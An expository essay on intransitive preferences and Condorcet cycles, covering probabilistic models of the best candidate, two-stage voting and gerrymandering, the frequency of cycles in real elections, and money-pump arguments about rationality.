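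Candidate a has a lower score than b when $\varphi + \varphi^3 < 1$, or when $\varphi$ is below about 0.682. The best guess is therefore a if $p$ exceeds about 0.594, and b otherwise. The table shows the probability that each candidate truly beats both of the others:

| Chance that a judgment is right | a | b | c | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 81.0% | 10.0% | under 0.1% | 9.0% |
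| 70 per cent | 49.0% | 29.6% | 0.4% | 21.0% |
| 60 per cent | 36.0% | 35.3% | 4.7% | 24.0% |
| 55 per cent | 30.2% | 32.9% | 12.1% | 24.8% |

To be the best, a has to beat both b and c, and the experts favoured it by only one vote in each comparison. Candidate b has to beat a, against the experts' majority, and c, which it is almost sure to beat because the experts favoured it unanimously. A majority of one is good evidence when the experts are reliable, which favours a, but it means little when they are nearly guessing, and b's unanimous win over c then counts for more.

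The cyclic list affects the answer. Without it, a and b tie 2–2, a beats c by 3 to 1, and b beats c by 4 to 0. The scores for a and b are then $2(1+\varphi^2)$ and $2(1+\varphi^4)$, so b is the best guess however reliable the experts are. If the company followed Condorcet's advice to ignore cyclic voters, it would discard three judgments that are as reliable as anyone else's and, if the experts are accurate, choose a different player.

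With three candidates, the best guess is the same whether or not we assume that the truth is a ranking, as long as we keep the cyclic list. If a beats both b and c, either result between b and c gives a ranking. The two assumptions can lead to different best guesses only with four or more candidates.

### Very reliable and very unreliable experts

When $\varphi$ is close to 0, a factor for a rival whom a beats is close to 1, while a factor for a rival who beats a by $k$ votes is close to $\varphi^{-k}$, which is very large. The score is then roughly $\varphi$ raised to minus the total of a's losing margins (tied pairs only double it). The best guess is therefore the candidate with the smallest total

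$$\sum_{b\neq a}\max(0,\; n_{ba}-n_{ab})$$

This is Tideman's rule, which the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed as an easily computed substitute for a rule by Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll). In the example, the totals are 0 for a, 1 for b and 6 for c, so a wins.

When $\varphi$ is $1-x$ for a small number $x$, a factor with margin $k$ is about $2-kx$. The product is therefore smallest for the candidate whose margins have the largest sum, counting defeats as negative. This candidate also has the highest Borda score, since each pairwise win on a ballot raises that sum by the same amount. In the example, the margins add up to 2 for a, 4 for b and −6 for c, so b wins.

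If several candidates tie under Tideman's or Borda's rule, the exact score may still separate them. Elkind and Shah therefore describe the model's two limits as refinements of these rules.

The more experts there are, the closer $p$ must be to one half for Borda's rule to give the best guess. Suppose 500 experts submit the same five lists in the same proportions. The margins are then 100, 100 and 500, and a is the best guess whenever $p$ exceeds about 0.501. In a large group of independent experts, a majority of 60 per cent is strong evidence even if each expert is right only slightly more than half the time.

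### Why a true ranking is harder to find

If we assume a true ranking instead, the low-noise limit is Kemeny's rule. It finds the ranking with the smallest total distance from the ballots and elects its top candidate. In the five-expert example, that ranking is abc, with a total distance of 4.

Assuming that the truth is a ranking makes the calculation much harder. The probability that candidate a is best is the sum of the probabilities of every possible truth in which a comes first. If the truth may be any tournament, the results between the other candidates are unrestricted, so we can handle each pair separately and those terms cancel. But in a ranking the results between the other candidates can't form a cycle, so we can't handle the pairs separately.

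With 20 candidates, Elkind and Shah's method multiplies only 19 factors for each candidate. They cite a proof that finding the most likely best candidate is NP-hard if the truth is a ranking. Finding a winner under Kemeny's rule is also NP-hard. So no known method for either problem is fast for every set of ballots once there are many candidates. Standard exact methods for finding a Kemeny ranking take a number of steps proportional to $m2^m$ for $m$ candidates. That is about 21 million for 20 candidates, which is easy for a computer, but about $7\times10^{19}$ for 60.

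The two models can also give different answers. Elkind and Shah give an example with three ballots, abcd, dabc and cdba. Candidates a and d each beat two rivals by one vote and lose to the third by one vote, so the tournament model can't separate them at any noise level. Kemeny's rule elects d. A ranking with d on top contradicts only the majority for c over d, because the majorities among d's rivals already form a ranking. A ranking with a on top contradicts the majority for d over a and at least one more, because a's rivals form a cycle in which b beats c, c beats d and d beats b. This cycle counts against a only if we are sure that the truth is a ranking.

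By Kemeny's standard, a candidate's penalty is the smallest total margin that we have to overrule to rank that candidate first. This penalty is the sum of the candidate's losing margins, which Tideman's rule counts, and the margins we have to overrule to rank everyone else. Elkind and Shah prove that a Tideman winner's penalty is at most twice a Kemeny winner's.

To see why, let a be the Tideman winner and b the Kemeny winner. Rank a first and b second, and keep the others in the order they have in the best ranking with b first. The new ranking overrules a's losing margins, at most b's losing margins, and the same margins among the other candidates as b's best ranking. Since a's losing margins add up to no more than b's, the total margin overruled is at most twice the total for b's best ranking. It is exactly twice for the ballots cbad, badc and adcb. Candidates a and b tie under Tideman's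 rule, but the best ranking with b first overrules a total margin of 1, and the best with a first overrules 2.

In practice, the results are usually much closer. Elkind and Shah simulated groups of 5 or 7 voters ranking 5 or 7 candidates, with 5,000 groups for each noise level. On average, the Tideman winner's total distance from the ballots was less than 0.3 per cent above the Kemeny winner's, and the Borda winner's was about 1 per cent above it.

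They also tested a rule for when nobody knows how reliable the voters are. It returns every candidate who is the best guess at some noise level, so in the five-expert example it returns a and b. In the simulations, it returned fewer than 1.2 candidates on average, and a single candidate more than 80 per cent of the time.

Every simulated voter submitted a ranking generated from a true ranking. The simulations therefore show that the tournament model is a good shortcut when the truth is a ranking. They don't test how well the model finds the best candidate when the truth is cyclic, which is the case it was introduced to handle.

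### When the company needs a single order

Sometimes the company must publish one order of all the players, not just a list of favourites. If it has estimated the probability of every match result, it can look for the order most likely to agree with all the results. Liu, Chen and Yan (2026), in *Close and Sort*, note that this problem is also NP-hard in general, but they solve it exactly for one family of match-ups that includes cycles.

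In this family, each player $i$ has two numbers, $x_i$ and $y_i$, and the log-odds that $i$ beats $j$ are $x_iy_j - y_ix_j$. We can draw each player as an arrow from the origin to the point $(x_i, y_i)$. A player is the favourite against anyone whose arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from their own, so three players whose arrows point in evenly spaced directions form a cycle. To find the best order, we add an arrow that cancels out the sum of the others, then list the players anticlockwise from it.

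The best order sometimes places fewer favourites above their opponents than another order does. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, four players can meet in six different matches. The order ABDC places the favourite higher in five of them, and CABD does so in four. CABD is still the more likely order, because ABDC ranks A above C, who is an overwhelming favourite against A. CABD's two errors, ranking C above B and D, go against weaker favourites.

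Liu and colleagues tested their method on AI language models that compared pairs of answers from other AI systems. When the majority judgments contained a cycle, the method's rankings fell short of the best possible ranking by 44 per cent less than rankings based on Borda's rule did.

### What the tournament model assumes

Elkind and Shah's rule looks for a candidate who truly beats everyone, but there may not be one. In a random tournament, a given candidate beats all $m-1$ rivals with probability $1/2^{m-1}$, and at most one candidate can do so. The probability that a Condorcet winner exists is therefore

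$$\frac{m}{2^{m-1}}$$

Under the model, before any expert has submitted a list, the search has a 75 per cent chance of success with three candidates, 31 per cent with five and about 2 per cent with ten.

The rule still returns an answer when the experts' judgments indicate that there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose that all five experts say a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, and that each judgment is right 90 per cent of the time. The rule declares a three-way tie for the most likely Condorcet winner, although the probability that there is one is about 1 in 20,000. Tideman's rule may still be a sensible way to choose in such cases, but the model no longer justifies using it.

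Treating all tournaments as equally likely is also a poor description of sport. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* makes the same objection to coin-toss models, because players usually differ in quality. The assumption also means that we can't learn anything about one match from the others. Suppose that five experts agree that a beats b and that b beats c, but favour c over a by 3 to 2. If each judgment is right 70 per cent of the time, the probability that c truly beats a is 70 per cent under the tournament model. If we instead assume a true ranking, the two unanimous results outweigh the narrow one, and a beats c with a probability of 94 per cent. For most sports, a realistic assumption would lie between these two, but then the simple product would no longer give the answer.

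Both models also assume that experts make their mistakes independently. This is rarely true, because experts read the same statistics and watch the same matches. Suppose again that each judgment is right 70 per cent of the time. If five independent experts agree on a match, the probability that they are right is 98.6 per cent, but it is still 70 per cent if all five copied the same source. An expert's own mistakes tend to be correlated as well, since someone who overrates a player will probably get several of that player's matches wrong.

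A company with past forecasts could estimate how often its experts are right and how often they make the same mistakes. It could then give less weight to experts who usually agree, but the answer would then depend on more than the margins.

### The likeliest winner of a round robin

In *A Model for Intransitive Preferences*, Saarinen, Tovey and Goldsmith (2014) propose a definition of the best option that works even when no option beats all the others. They start with the probability that each option beats each other one, and imagine a round robin among the options. The best option is the one most likely to finish with the highest Copeland score, either alone or tied. They propose the definition as a model of one person's preferences, but it also applies to players.

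With three players, this definition agrees with Elkind and Shah's, given the same probabilities. Either one player wins both of their matches, or the results form a cycle and all three tie for first, which adds the same amount to everyone's chances. In the five-expert example with $p$ at 60 per cent, the chance of finishing first or joint first is 60 per cent for a and 59 per cent for b.

With four players, the two definitions can give different results. Suppose that a always beats b and c but always loses to d, that d beats each of b and c only 30 per cent of the time, and that b and c are evenly matched.

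| Player | Chance of winning every match | Chance of finishing first or joint first |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0% | 91% |
| b | 0% | 35% |
| c | 0% | 35% |
| d | 9% | 51% |

Only d can beat everyone, so d is the most likely Condorcet winner. But a always wins two matches, which is enough to finish at least joint first unless d wins all three. So a is the better answer for a company that wants to know who will do best against the whole field.

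The drawback is that the answer depends on who else is in the field. If three more players entered who always lost to d and always beat a, d would overtake a, even though none of the original match-ups had changed. Someone could produce the same effect by entering several weak players to help a favourite.

The exact probabilities are also hard to calculate. Ten players have 45 matches, which can turn out in about $3.5\times10^{13}$ ways, and the direct method has to consider all of them. Saarinen and colleagues save some work by ordering the outcomes so that only one result changes at a time, but they still have to go through every outcome. They leave open whether a fast exact method exists. If every match is a coin toss, they have a fast method for finding upper and lower bounds, but the upper bound is too weak to be useful when there are many players.

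Simulation is a practical alternative. A computer can simulate 100,000 random round robins among ten players in a few million steps, with a standard error of at most 0.16 percentage points for each player's estimated chance of winning. Saarinen and colleagues warn that simulation can mislead when many players each have a tiny chance of winning, because luck may make equally good players look different. Errors that small rarely matter to a company that only wants to find the best player, and its estimates of the match probabilities are likely to be much less accurate than the simulation.

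## Group votes computed from members' votes

In two-stage voting, the members of each party, department or district first vote among themselves, and the group then submits one ballot to the main election. If the group decides each pair of candidates by majority, its ballot can be cyclic even though every member has a ranking, which is Condorcet's paradox. Asking everyone again won't remove this kind of cycle, because the members will give the same answers.

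*Vote swapping in irresolute two-tier voting procedures* models such a system as two rules. The first turns the members' rankings into a group vote, and the second determines the winner or winners from the group votes. In the examples below, both rules compare each pair of options by majority vote.

### Winning with fewer than half the votes

Counting votes in two stages, first within districts and then across them, can reverse a result even with only two candidates. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, gives an example with 15 voters in five districts of three. One party wins all three votes in two districts and one vote in each of the other three. It has 9 of the 15 votes but loses the election because it loses three of the five districts. Miller's real examples include the British general election of 1951 and the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2016.

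A candidate can win a two-stage vote with a bare majority in a bare majority of the groups. In Miller's districts that is 6 votes out of 15, and with many large districts it is just over a quarter of all votes. When there are three or more candidates, the two-stage vote may reverse the overall majority's preference between some pairs of candidates but not others, which can turn a ranking into a cycle.

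### Nine members in three groups

Suppose that groups 1 and 2 each have three members with the rankings abc, bca and cab, while all three members of group 3 have the ranking bac.

| | a or b | b or c | a or c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | a, 2–1 | b, 2–1 | c, 2–1 | cyclic |
| Group 2 | a, 2–1 | b, 2–1 | c, 2–1 | cyclic |
| Group 3 | b, 3–0 | b, 3–0 | a, 3–0 | bac |
| The three group votes | a, 2–1 | b, 3–0 | c, 2–1 | cyclic |
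| All nine members pooled | b, 5–4 | b, 7–2 | a, 5–4 | bac |

The group votes form a cycle, but the nine members counted together rank b over a over c. The two counts give different results for two of the three pairs. For instance, five members prefer b to a, but three of them are in group 3, where two would have been enough to win. The four who prefer a to b win both group 1 and group 2, with two members in each.

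What the groups failed to pass on is the size of each majority. A group vote records only who won each pair, so a 2–1 result in group 1 counts for as much as a 3–0 result in group 3. If the groups had sent their margins instead, the main election could simply have added them up:

| Margin | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| b over c | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
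| a over c | −1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |

The totals equal the margins among all nine members, so b beats a by one vote, b beats c by five, and a beats c by one. This works for groups of any size. The totals also determine the order of the Borda scores and the winners under Tideman's and Kemeny's rules, because these depend only on margins. They don't include how many members put each candidate first, so they aren't enough for a rule that counts first places.

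Groups may have reasons not to send margins. In a group of three, a margin of 3 reveals how every member voted. Adding margins also gives large groups more influence than small ones, which is a problem if, say, departments are supposed to have an equal voice. Groups could instead send each margin as a percentage of their membership, but the total would no longer match the pooled comparison when group sizes differ.

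### Putting the same members into different groups

One might hope to avoid the problem by requiring every group to submit a ranking. But the same nine members can produce an overall cycle even if no group vote is cyclic. The outcome depends on who sits with whom:

| Members of the three groups | Group votes | Overall result |
|---|---|---|
| abc, bca, cab / abc, bca, cab / bac, bac, bac | cyclic, cyclic, bac | cyclic |
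| abc, abc, bac / bca, bca, bac / cab, cab, bac | abc, bca, cab | cyclic |
| abc, cab, bac / abc, cab, bac / bca, bca, bac | abc, abc, bca | abc |
| abc, bca, bac / abc, bca, bac / cab, cab, bac | bac, bac, cab | bac |

In the second row, each group submits a ranking, and Condorcet's paradox occurs among the groups instead of inside them. The last two rows show that whoever assigns members to groups can make either a or b the winner. No grouping makes c the Condorcet winner, because only two members prefer c to b, which is enough for c to beat b in one group but not in two.

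Laffond and Laine (2000), in *Representation in majority tournaments*, show that the outcome under all Condorcet choice rules depends on how the electorate is divided into constituencies, and can be entirely different from the outcome with a single constituency. Members can exploit this by trading votes. *Vote swapping in irresolute two-tier voting procedures* studies pairs of voters who agree to exchange their votes. In the first row of the table, if the abc member of group 1 exchanges ballots with a member of group 3, the group votes become bca, cyclic and bac, and b beats both rivals. The swap doesn't change the pooled comparison, because the nine ballots are the same.

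Some two-stage rules give the same result however voters are grouped, but they are unattractive. In *Gerrymander-proof Representative Democracies*, Bervoets and Merlin (2010) prove that if each jurisdiction must respect a unanimous vote of its members, a rule can resist regrouping only if it gives every voter the power to overrule unanimity. Suppose there are two candidates, a and b. A group reports b only if all its members want b, and b wins only if all the groups report b. The grouping then makes no difference, but a single voter who wants a can impose a on everyone else. Adding up margins also resists regrouping, because the total is the same however we divide the voters, and it doesn't let one voter overrule all the others.

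### Why a large enough group can submit any ballot

McGarvey's theorem, which an earlier section applied to criteria, also means that a large enough group can submit any tournament at all, even if every member has a ranking. The construction goes one pair at a time:

1. Choose a pair, and call the candidate who should win x and the other one y. List the remaining candidates in any order, $z_1, z_2, \ldots, z_k$.
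2. Add a voter with the ranking $x, y, z_1, z_2, \ldots, z_k$.
3. Add a second voter with the ranking $z_k, \ldots, z_2, z_1, x, y$.
4. Repeat these steps with two new voters for every other pair.

The two voters agree only that x is better than y, so together they give x a margin of 2 over y, and their other preferences cancel out, as with the criteria.

For a cycle among a, b and c, the construction gives six voters:

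| Desired result | First voter | Second voter |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | abc | cab |
| b over c | bca | abc |
| c over a | cab | bca |

Each of the three rankings from Condorcet's paradox appears twice, so in this example the method uses twice as many voters as necessary. For $n$ candidates it uses $n(n-1)$ voters, or 380 for 20 candidates. If we need an odd number of voters, we can remove any one of them, since that changes each margin from 2 to 1 or 3 and reverses no majority. We can also enlarge the majority for a particular pair of candidates by adding more copies of the two voters for that pair.

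McGarvey's method is simple but uses more voters than necessary. According to *What Majority Decisions Are Possible*, Stearns later found a construction that uses only as many voters as there are candidates. The number of voters that suffices for every tournament on $n$ candidates grows even more slowly, in proportion to $n/\log n$.

The theorem implies that a large enough group of consistent members can produce any tournament by majority vote. A two-stage election that accepts majority votes from such groups therefore can't safely exclude any pattern in advance.

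### What small groups cannot produce

A group with a fixed number of members can produce only some of the possible tournaments once there are enough candidates. For example, twenty candidates allow $2^{190}$ tournaments, but three voters can submit only about $2^{181}$ different sets of rankings, so they cannot produce most of the tournaments.

Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026), in *Tournaments determined by three and five voters*, recount that three voters can produce every tournament with up to seven candidates, but not every tournament with eight. There are 6,880 tournaments with eight candidates, counting those that differ only in the candidates' names as the same, and three voters can't produce 96 of them.

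Cycles cause the difficulty. Each link in a cyclic triple needs at least two of the three votes, so the three links need at least six in total, which is the most that three rankings can supply. Each voter must therefore disagree with exactly one link, and each with a different one, as in group 1. In a tournament with overlapping cyclic triples, every triple imposes this condition, and if there are enough of them, no three rankings can meet all the conditions.

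In a group of three, the winner of each pair has at least two thirds of the votes. For the 96 tournaments with eight candidates, no electorate of any size can give every pair's winner more than 65 per cent at the same time, so a group of three can't produce them. In the same paper, from July 2026, Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan found 1,013 tournaments with ten candidates that no three voters can produce, even though every pair's winner can get exactly two thirds of the votes in some larger electorate.

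Nobody yet knows the smallest number of candidates for which five voters can't produce every tournament. It is at most 41, because there are $2^{820}$ tournaments with 41 candidates and only about $2^{816}$ sets of five rankings. The July paper showed that the number lies between 12 and 38. In September 2026, Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026), in *Tournaments not inducible by five voters*, narrowed the range to between 13 and 22. A committee of five can therefore produce any tournament with up to 12 candidates, but not every tournament with 22.

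To establish the lower bound, they checked all of the roughly 900 million tournaments with 11 candidates and every way of adding a twelfth. The upper bound began with a very evenly balanced tournament of 23 candidates, in which each candidate beats exactly 11 others. If the candidates are numbered from 0 to 22, candidate $i$ beats candidate $j$ whenever $j-i$ leaves the same remainder as a nonzero square number when divided by 23. An earlier team had given up on this case after six weeks of computing, but Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan showed in 22 hours on a laptop that no five rankings produce this tournament. They then found 22-candidate tournaments with the same property by removing a candidate from other tournaments that are just as balanced.

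Reversing a single result in the 23-candidate tournament turns it into one that five voters can produce. These limits hardly matter for most committees, because a committee of five seldom chooses among more than 12 candidates. How often the members' rankings combine into a cycle matters more in practice.

### How often small groups cycle

The traditional way to estimate how often majority preferences form a cycle is to assume that each member is equally likely to have any ranking, independently of the others. Three members ranking three candidates then have $6^3 = 216$ possible combinations of rankings. Majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a only if each member disagrees with a different one of these preferences, so the rankings must be abc, bca and cab. The members can hold these rankings in six different ways. The opposite cycle requires acb, cba and bac, which gives six more. Therefore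 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6 per cent, produce a cycle.

| Members | Chance of a cycle among three candidates |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6 per cent |
| 5 | 6.9 per cent |
| 9 | 7.8 per cent |
| Very many | 8.8 per cent |

To find the last figure, we can work out the chance that a beats both b and c. A voter who ranks a first or last treats the two pairs alike, and a voter who ranks a second treats them differently. The correlation between the two comparisons is therefore 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. With very many voters, the two margins follow a normal distribution with that correlation, and the probability that both are positive is

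$$\frac14 + \frac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin\frac13 \approx 0.304$$

Each of the three candidates has a 30.4 per cent chance of being the Condorcet winner, so the chance that there is one is 91.2 per cent and the chance of a cycle is 8.8 per cent. In a very large electorate of this kind, the chance of having no Condorcet winner rises to about a quarter with five candidates and almost half with ten.

Voting in groups also raises the risk of a cycle. If nine members rank a, b and c at random and vote in three groups of three, the group votes produce an overall cycle 10.1 per cent of the time, compared with 7.8 per cent when all nine vote together. For a huge electorate divided into very many large districts, the risk is 14.6 per cent, compared with 8.8 per cent without districts. The margins for a over b and a over c tend to rise and fall together, which makes cycles less likely. Counting only the winner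 in each district, and not the margin, weakens this connection.

Real small groups often lack a Condorcet winner, though not always because of a cycle. Todd and Volić (2026) examined 22,309 polls from a free online voting service in *BallotRank* and found that 26 per cent had no Condorcet winner. Many of these polls had few voters and long lists of options. Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion* gives figures for the non-political polls from Andrew Myers, who runs the service. Of those with at least 10 votes, 17 per cent had no Condorcet winner, compared with 1.2 per cent of those with at least 300.

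Ties probably explain much of the difference. If ten voters are each equally likely to prefer either of two options, they split 5–5 about a quarter of the time, and a tie, like a cycle, can leave a poll without a Condorcet winner. The share of small polls with a cycle at the top is therefore probably well below 26 per cent. The pattern still suggests that a department or a party executive should expect the problem far more often than a city should.

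### Why mass elections rarely cycle

The figure of 8.8 per cent for very many voters is a poor guide to real elections. Regenwetter, Grofman and colleagues, in *Behavioral Social Choice*, object that if all rankings are equally likely, the population the voters are drawn from is perfectly tied on every pair. Any majority among the voters is then due to chance, however many voters there are. Regenwetter and colleagues show that if the population is not tied in this way, the chance of a cycle approaches zero as the number of voters grows, unless the population itself has cyclic majorities.

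A small lead in the population has little effect on how a small committee votes, but it practically decides the vote of a mass electorate. Suppose that 51 per cent of a population prefers a to b. In a randomly chosen committee of nine, a majority still prefers b about 47 per cent of the time. Among 100,001 randomly chosen voters, the chance of a majority for b is less than one in a billion.

Counts of real ranked ballots agree with this. Todd and Volić also looked at public elections in three countries, along with 28 officer elections of the American Psychological Association, which are part of the American total:

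| Country | Elections | Average number of voters | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 70,794 | 2 |
| Scotland | 1,070 | 5,125 | 14 |
| Australia | 328 | 48,475 | 0 |

Sixteen of the 1,936 elections, or 0.8 per cent, had no Condorcet winner, and some of the Scottish cases may be ties. Scotland's council elections had the fewest voters on average and the most candidates, and both make it more likely that there is no Condorcet winner.

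The two American cases were real cycles, but each depended on one narrow result. In a 2021 election for the Minneapolis city council, with roughly 10,000 voters, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had preferred Arab instead, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. In that election, 24 voters could have removed the cycle by switching their preference from Manigo to Hutchinson.

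Most countries don't collect ranked ballots in national elections, but researchers can infer voters' rankings from surveys. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys taken after 253 elections in 59 countries, in which respondents rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. They converted each person's ratings into a ranking, with ties where the ratings were equal. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had cyclic majorities at the top, and only one of the 41 presidential elections did, in Peru in 2011. That cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups. They found cycles in 5 of the 8,099 triples of parties or candidates, including cycles below the top.

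Ratings can't express a cyclic preference, so the surveys test only whether voters with consistent preferences produce cyclic majorities. They are good evidence that this almost never happens in national elections.

Barbaro and Kurella attribute the result mainly to ideology. Voters tend to rate parties lower the further those parties are from their own position, so they rarely rank a party last if it lies between the other two. Every possible ranking still appears in a large sample, so strict single-peakedness fails, but the rankings needed for a cycle are too rare to produce one.

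Close results alone therefore do not make a cycle likely. In the Dutch sample from 2017, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. D66 also narrowly beat GroenLinks, so reversing the first two results would create a cycle. But only 50 of the 938 respondents held the ranking that counts against both of those results, with GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 third. A slightly different sample would be very unlikely to contain enough extra voters with that ranking to reverse both.

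A large district that submits a group vote will thus almost always submit a ranking. The main election may still produce a cycle because it counts only one ballot per district, and three districts with the rankings abc, bca and cab are enough to create one.

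## Whether a cyclic preference is irrational

A voter who states a cyclic preference by mistake will usually correct it when asked again, but another voter may stand by hers even after someone points out the cycle. Many decision theorists would call the second voter irrational. They argue that people with cyclic preferences can lose money and get nothing in return, and that they have no good way to choose when all three options are available.

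### The money pump

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens in 1955 with a professor who has a choice of contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (a), an associate professorship at $5,500 (b) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (c). A higher rank matters more to her than $500, but $1,000 matters more than rank. She therefore prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. She starts with contract a, and the dean charges her $20 for each change:

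| Offer | Why she accepts | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| c instead of a | It pays $1,000 more | $20 |
| b instead of c | Higher rank for only $500 less | $40 |
| a instead of b | Higher rank for only $500 less | $60 |

She ends up with the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can begin again. The argument that this makes her preferences irrational has four premises:

1. She will pay for each swap.
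2. She doesn't take the later offers into account.
3. Her preference between two contracts doesn't depend on what else is available.
4. Preferences that expose someone to this kind of loss are irrational.

### Refusing to trade

The simplest way out is to stop trading. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that a rational person would refuse as soon as she realised what was going on. But any refusal goes against one of her preferences. By the time the dean makes his last offer, she has lost $40 she can't recover, so she only has to decide whether a is worth $20 more than b. If she prefers a at all, she should be willing to pay something for it, and the dean could make a profit even by charging a penny. She has a reason to refuse only if she considers the whole series of offers.

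Thinking ahead protects her from this scheme. Suppose she knows that the dean will make exactly these three offers. She can predict that she would accept the third, so if she accepts the second, she will end up holding a and will have lost $60. If she refuses the second, she keeps c and has lost only $20, which she prefers. She therefore accepts the first offer and refuses the second, paying $20 for a contract she prefers to her original one, so the dean hasn't exploited her.

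Gustafsson's answer is a scheme that works on people who think ahead. The dean begins by asking for $20 to let her keep a and hear no more offers. If she refuses, he will offer to swap a for b at no charge, and if she refuses that too, he will offer to swap a for c at no charge. She works out her decisions from the last offer to the first:

| Offer | Result if she accepts | Result if she refuses | Decision |
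|---|---|---|---|
| Third: swap a for c | c | a | accept |
| Second: swap a for b | b | c | accept |
| First: pay $20 to keep a | a, minus $20 | b | accept |

She pays $20 for a contract she could have kept for free by refusing all three offers. A longer version of the scheme costs her more than $1 million, if small changes in the sums don't alter her preferences.

The dean could also exploit her by repeating each offer she refuses, up to three offers in total. But that scheme works only if she trusts herself to choose rationally even after an irrational choice. The version in the table doesn't need that assumption, because the offers end as soon as she pays.

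One might object that she was right to pay, since she couldn't count on herself to refuse the later offers. Gustafsson agrees that paying was reasonable given her preferences, but he blames the preferences, because she couldn't count on herself only because they were cyclic.

She might do better by deciding in advance to refuse every offer and sticking to that plan. But if the dean reached his last offer, she would have to turn down c, even though it is free, she prefers it to a, and no more offers could follow. Gustafsson assumes that a rational person considers only the options still open to her. Someone who thinks it can be rational to keep to a plan for its own sake will reject that assumption and therefore the money-pump argument.

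### Preferences that depend on the alternative

The professor's contracts are the same whichever two she compares, but some options change depending on what they are compared with. Bar-Hillel and Margalit, in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (1988), describe a bettor who wins a fixed prize for naming the winner of a race between two runners. To give their example some numbers, suppose that a beats b 55 per cent of the time, b beats c 60 per cent of the time, and c beats a 65 per cent of the time. The bettor should back a against b, b against c, and c against a.

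Nobody can use this cycle to keep taking money from her. If she has backed a against b, she won't pay to switch to c, because c isn't running. She might pay someone to replace b with c and let her back c, since that would raise her chance of winning from 55 to 65 per cent. After that she will pay nothing more, because she already has the best chance that any of the races offers. She ranks the races consistently even though her choices among runners are cyclic.

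Some people also care about what they turn down. Gustafsson considers someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. If we treat staying at home out of cowardice as a separate option, the cycle disappears. Similarly, a voter might be happy to elect a newcomer over a stranger but think it disloyal to elect the same newcomer over a long-serving mayor.

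If we could split options like this whenever we wanted, no choices would ever count as cyclic and transitivity would rule nothing out. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as different only if a rational person could care about the difference. A rational person could care about whether she acted out of cowardice. But Gustafsson thinks she couldn't care about whether she could have kept *a* for free, so the professor can't escape the money pump by saying that she dislikes paying unnecessarily.

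According to Veit's *Rationality and Intransitivity* (2024), the economist Paul Anand (1993) objected that calling cyclic preferences a logical mistake relies on the same premise, that adding or removing an option can't change a person's preference between two others. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared "preferred to" with "longer than", which has to be transitive if we are to measure length. Anand responded by comparing it with sport, where a lower-ranked team may have the right players to beat the best one. Neither comparison shows whether preference is more like length or more like winning at sport, and Veit reads Anand as making only that point.

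### Does exploitation show irrationality?

Few people meet such a dean, and a voter who casts one ballot has nothing to trade. Rizzo argues in *Inconsistency is not pathological* that a rule well suited to its environment can lead to intransitive choices without bad consequences. Veit gives the example of a model by Houston and colleagues (2007) in which an animal tries to survive the winter. It can look for food in three ways, which differ in how likely it is to find any and how likely a predator is to catch it. At intermediate energy levels, the strategy that gives it the best chance of survival includes intransitive choices.

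Gustafsson replies that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force someone to act irrationally in some possible situation, because being rational shouldn't depend on luck. On this principle, the argument doesn't depend on how much people are likely to lose, so it doesn't matter how rare such deans are. Without the principle, the money pump shows only that cyclic preferences are dangerous in some situations.

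Baumann objects that the argument proves too much. The drinker from the first section can taste a difference of 500 grains of sugar but not 400. Someone could pay her a cent to swap an unsweetened coffee for one with 400 grains, and another cent to swap that for one with 800. She can taste the difference between the first cup and the last, so she might then pay 20 cents to get the first one back. She would lose 18 cents overall, yet many theorists don't consider her irrational. Gustafsson disagrees and uses money pumps to defend transitivity in full, including for indifference.

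Baumann also argues that if someone has good reasons for a cyclic preference, any irrationality that follows is unavoidable and she isn't to blame for it, so the quality of her reasons matters. Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that with twelve options and twelve equally important criteria, each option in a cycle can be better than the next on eleven criteria. It is hard to call someone unreasonable for a preference with that much support. Simple rules that sometimes produce cycles can also be worth using because they save effort, as rounding does in arithmetic.

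Fishburn (1991) contrasts theorists who attribute cycles to carelessness or bias with others who think careful comparison can produce them, in *Nontransitive Preferences in Decision Theory*. Butler and Blavatskyy take the second view, and conclude that intransitive choices can be justified when people choose whichever option will probably turn out better. Veit rejects the search for a single true theory of rationality and treats transitivity as a simplification that suits some models but not others.

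### Choosing from all three options

A cyclic preference can cause trouble even in a single choice. If the professor must choose from all three contracts at once, she will prefer another to whichever one she takes. Rubinstein and Segal describe people with such preferences as paralysed when they have more than two options.

In 1964 the economist Gordon Tullock argued that cyclic preferences are logically impossible. If someone prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, he reasoned, she must still prefer one option to the other two when all three are available. If that option is a, she prefers a to c, which contradicts her preference for c over a. Baumann replies that a preference is always between two options. Choosing a from all three doesn't commit her to preferring a to c, so there is no contradiction.

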